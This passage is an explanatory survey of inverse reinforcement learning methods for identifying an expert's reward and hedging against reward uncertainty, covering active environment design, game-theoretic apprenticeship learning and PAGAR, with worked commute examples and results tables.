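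1. Put the states in pairs, and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair. Its choice reveals which one it prefers. The winners meet again in the next environment until one state is left, and a similar contest finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, offer a standard gamble: stay there forever, or go to the best or the worst state forever. Halve the range of possible odds each time.

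Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0, and a third state 0.7. The agent chooses between the third state and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. It refuses the gamble when the chance of the best state is 50%, accepts at 75%, and refuses at 62.5%, so the third state must be worth between 0.625 and 0.75. This search can be run for all the states at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

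The reward's scale and any constant added to it remain ambiguous, and a constant reward still explains any behaviour. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability, to distinguish it from *experimental* unidentifiability, which better experiments can remove.

Few observers can rearrange the world this freely. For a limited list of environments, Amin and Singh propose greedily choosing the one that rules out the largest volume of candidate rewards when the agent responds in the least informative way. They tried this on 10-by-10 mazes in which the observer could place the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the average error in the worst-estimated square was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and settings they found.

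### Choosing the most informative dynamics

Villin and colleagues assume a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature, whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure how much the expert's policy in an environment would change if the weights changed slightly. The directions of weight change that affect the policy form the environment's *identifiable subspace*. The other directions correspond to reward shaping and to changes in the rewards of states the agent can't reach. The method removes these directions from its estimates so that random noise can't move the weights along them.

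In the commute with unknown c and j, the original environment has one such blind direction, because raising c by 1 and lowering j by 4 leaves every choice the same. An evening on which the ring road jams with probability 80% provides about twice as much information about this direction as one at 50%, and about a sixth more than one on which a jam is certain. When a jam is certain, the driver almost always avoids the ring road and so makes few informative choices.

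This calculation uses the true rewards, which the learner doesn't know, so the method starts with a warm-up that cycles through all the available environments. In each later round, it estimates how much information each environment would add in directions where the data so far contain little, observes the expert in the environment with the highest score, and re-estimates the weights from all the demonstrations.

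After the warm-up, the policy's worst loss across the available environments falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the loss. The loss falls faster than the error in the reward weights, which shrinks like 1/√n, because near the right reward the loss depends on the square of that error.

The rate depends on the number of identifiable directions, while the number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. An environment outside the list can have an additional loss that no amount of data removes. This loss comes from directions that matter there but are invisible in every environment on the list.

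Villin and colleagues tested the method on random processes with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had 100 demonstrations and could use ten environments, except for those restricted to one. The table shows each learner's worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments differ from one another about equally in the first column and unevenly in the second.

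| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using more than one environment, while the choice of environments matters more in the second column. In the fourth and fifth rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new ones than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, although transfer is the main reason for learning a reward.

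The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from a second test, with 100 small mazes. There the active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. However, this was the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. (Villin and colleagues can't compute the warm-up length that their theory requires, so they set it to a third of the budget.)

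The method often picked mazes with no route to any goal. These mazes are useful because an expert who wanders in one reveals that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

The experiments gave every state and action its own feature, so assuming that the features were known did not limit them. In larger problems, someone would have to supply the right list of features. Assuming the wrong temperature is less serious, since it adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model. All the tests used small processes that allow exact calculation, and Villin and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

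### Playing against the unknown reward

More demonstrations may be unavailable, or the task may not require knowing the reward. Suppose two rewards are still possible, and a designer has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

Choosing A or B risks getting 0, while C guarantees 6. Tossing a coin between A and B gives only 5 on average under either reward, so C best protects against the worst case.

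Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, apply this reasoning to imitation. As in the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. One player chooses a policy ψ, possibly a random mixture of several. The other then chooses the weights w that make this policy look worst compared with the expert:

$$\max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\; w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E$$

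Here μ(ψ) and μ_E are the expected discounted feature totals of the policy and the expert. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The value of the game is never below zero, because the first player can always match the expert's totals.

It can also be above zero, and then the apprentice is certain to do better than the expert. Suppose the two features are travel time and traffic jams, and the driver wants less of both. If the expert spends 30 minutes on the road and meets a jam on one trip in ten, a policy that takes 25 minutes and meets a jam on one trip in twenty is better whatever the weights. Feature matching would instead copy the expert's 30 minutes.

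This advantage comes from knowing the sign of each feature's weight. If the driver might enjoy jams, the other player could choose weights under which fewer jams are worse. If every feature might be good or bad, no policy is certain to beat the expert, and the best guarantee again comes from matching the expert.

The algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's, and shrinks the weights of the features on which the policy did well. This gives the other features more influence on the next policy. At the end, the apprentice picks one of these policies at random and uses it from then on. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 1,000 only triples it.

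Syed and Schapire also cover the case with no expert, where the apprentice maximises its worst-case value using only what the designer knows about the features.

### A protagonist and an antagonist

Large problems need a way to search for harmful rewards without a list of features. *PAGAR* (2023), short for protagonist antagonist guided adversarial reward, introduces a method with two policies. The protagonist is the policy that the user will deploy, and the antagonist tries to do as well as possible under the current reward. Training looks for a reward under which the antagonist is far ahead, and then improves the protagonist until it catches up. If U_r(π) is the value of a policy π under reward r, the aim is

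$$\min_{\pi_P}\,\max_{r \in R}\,\Big[\max_{\pi_A} U_r(\pi_A) - U_r(\pi_P)\Big],$$

where R contains only rewards under which the demonstrations score highly.

The quantity in brackets is regret, the amount lost by not knowing the reward in advance. In the table of three policies, C has a regret of 4 under both rewards, while A and B each risk a regret of 10, so C also minimises the worst-case regret. But the two criteria can lead to different choices. Suppose that C isn't available and that B is worth only 1 under reward 2. The mixture with the best worst-case value takes B ten times out of eleven, because even the best policy earns only 1 under reward 2. The mixture with the smallest worst-case regret takes A ten times out of eleven, because the wrong policy loses 10 under reward 1 but only 1 under reward 2.

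*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version built on GAIL. Each round has four steps:

1. Run both policies and record what they do.
2. Improve the antagonist on the current reward.
3. Improve the protagonist on the same reward, with an additional term that uses the antagonist's data.
4. Adjust the discriminator, which defines the reward, to challenge the protagonist. A penalty applies if the discriminator's loss on the expert's and antagonist's data is above a set bound.

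The reward is r = log(π_A/D − π_A), where π_A is the antagonist's policy and D is the discriminator's output. This is AIRL's single-step formula rearranged, with the antagonist as the learner and D high for the antagonist's data instead of the expert's.

*PAGAR* reports better results than the baselines on complex imitation tasks with few demonstrations. Hedging should help most in this setting, because many rewards fit a small dataset. The results are evidence only about the protagonist's policy. The method isn't designed to find the expert's reward, and the last reward it trains on is chosen to be difficult for the protagonist.

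### What hedging costs

A cautious policy gives up value whenever the more likely reward turns out to be right. If the designer is 90% sure of reward 1, A is worth 9 on average and C is worth 6. C has the higher average only if the designer is less than 60% sure of each reward.

A regularised min-max method falls in between. It admits every reward but penalises those that conflict with the designer's prior beliefs, so the adversary chooses an implausible reward only if the gain outweighs the penalty. With a penalty of 3 on reward 2, the best mixture takes A 30% of the time and C otherwise. It earns 7.2 if reward 1 is true and 4.2 if reward 2 is. With a penalty of 10, the designer optimises for reward 1 alone. The penalty ψ(r) in the adversarial game of maximum causal entropy can play this role if it reflects the designer's beliefs about the reward and wasn't chosen just for convenience.

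The result also depends heavily on which rewards the designer allows. Suppose the city widens the ring road, so it jams on 5% of evenings instead of 20%, and the observer has seen only the old commute. A reward of −10 for a clear road and +30 for a jam fits that commute, since 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 30 = −2. Under this reward, the widened ring road is worth −8 and the back streets −3.7. A policy that guards against every compatible reward would therefore avoid the ring road even though it now jams less often.

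We can fix this by ruling out rewards that rate a jam above a clear road. The widened ring road is then worth at least −2.8 under every remaining reward, so the cautious policy takes it. This restriction seems safe for commuters, but we can't confirm it from the commute alone, and the guarantee wouldn't cover a driver who welcomed jams as an excuse for getting home late.
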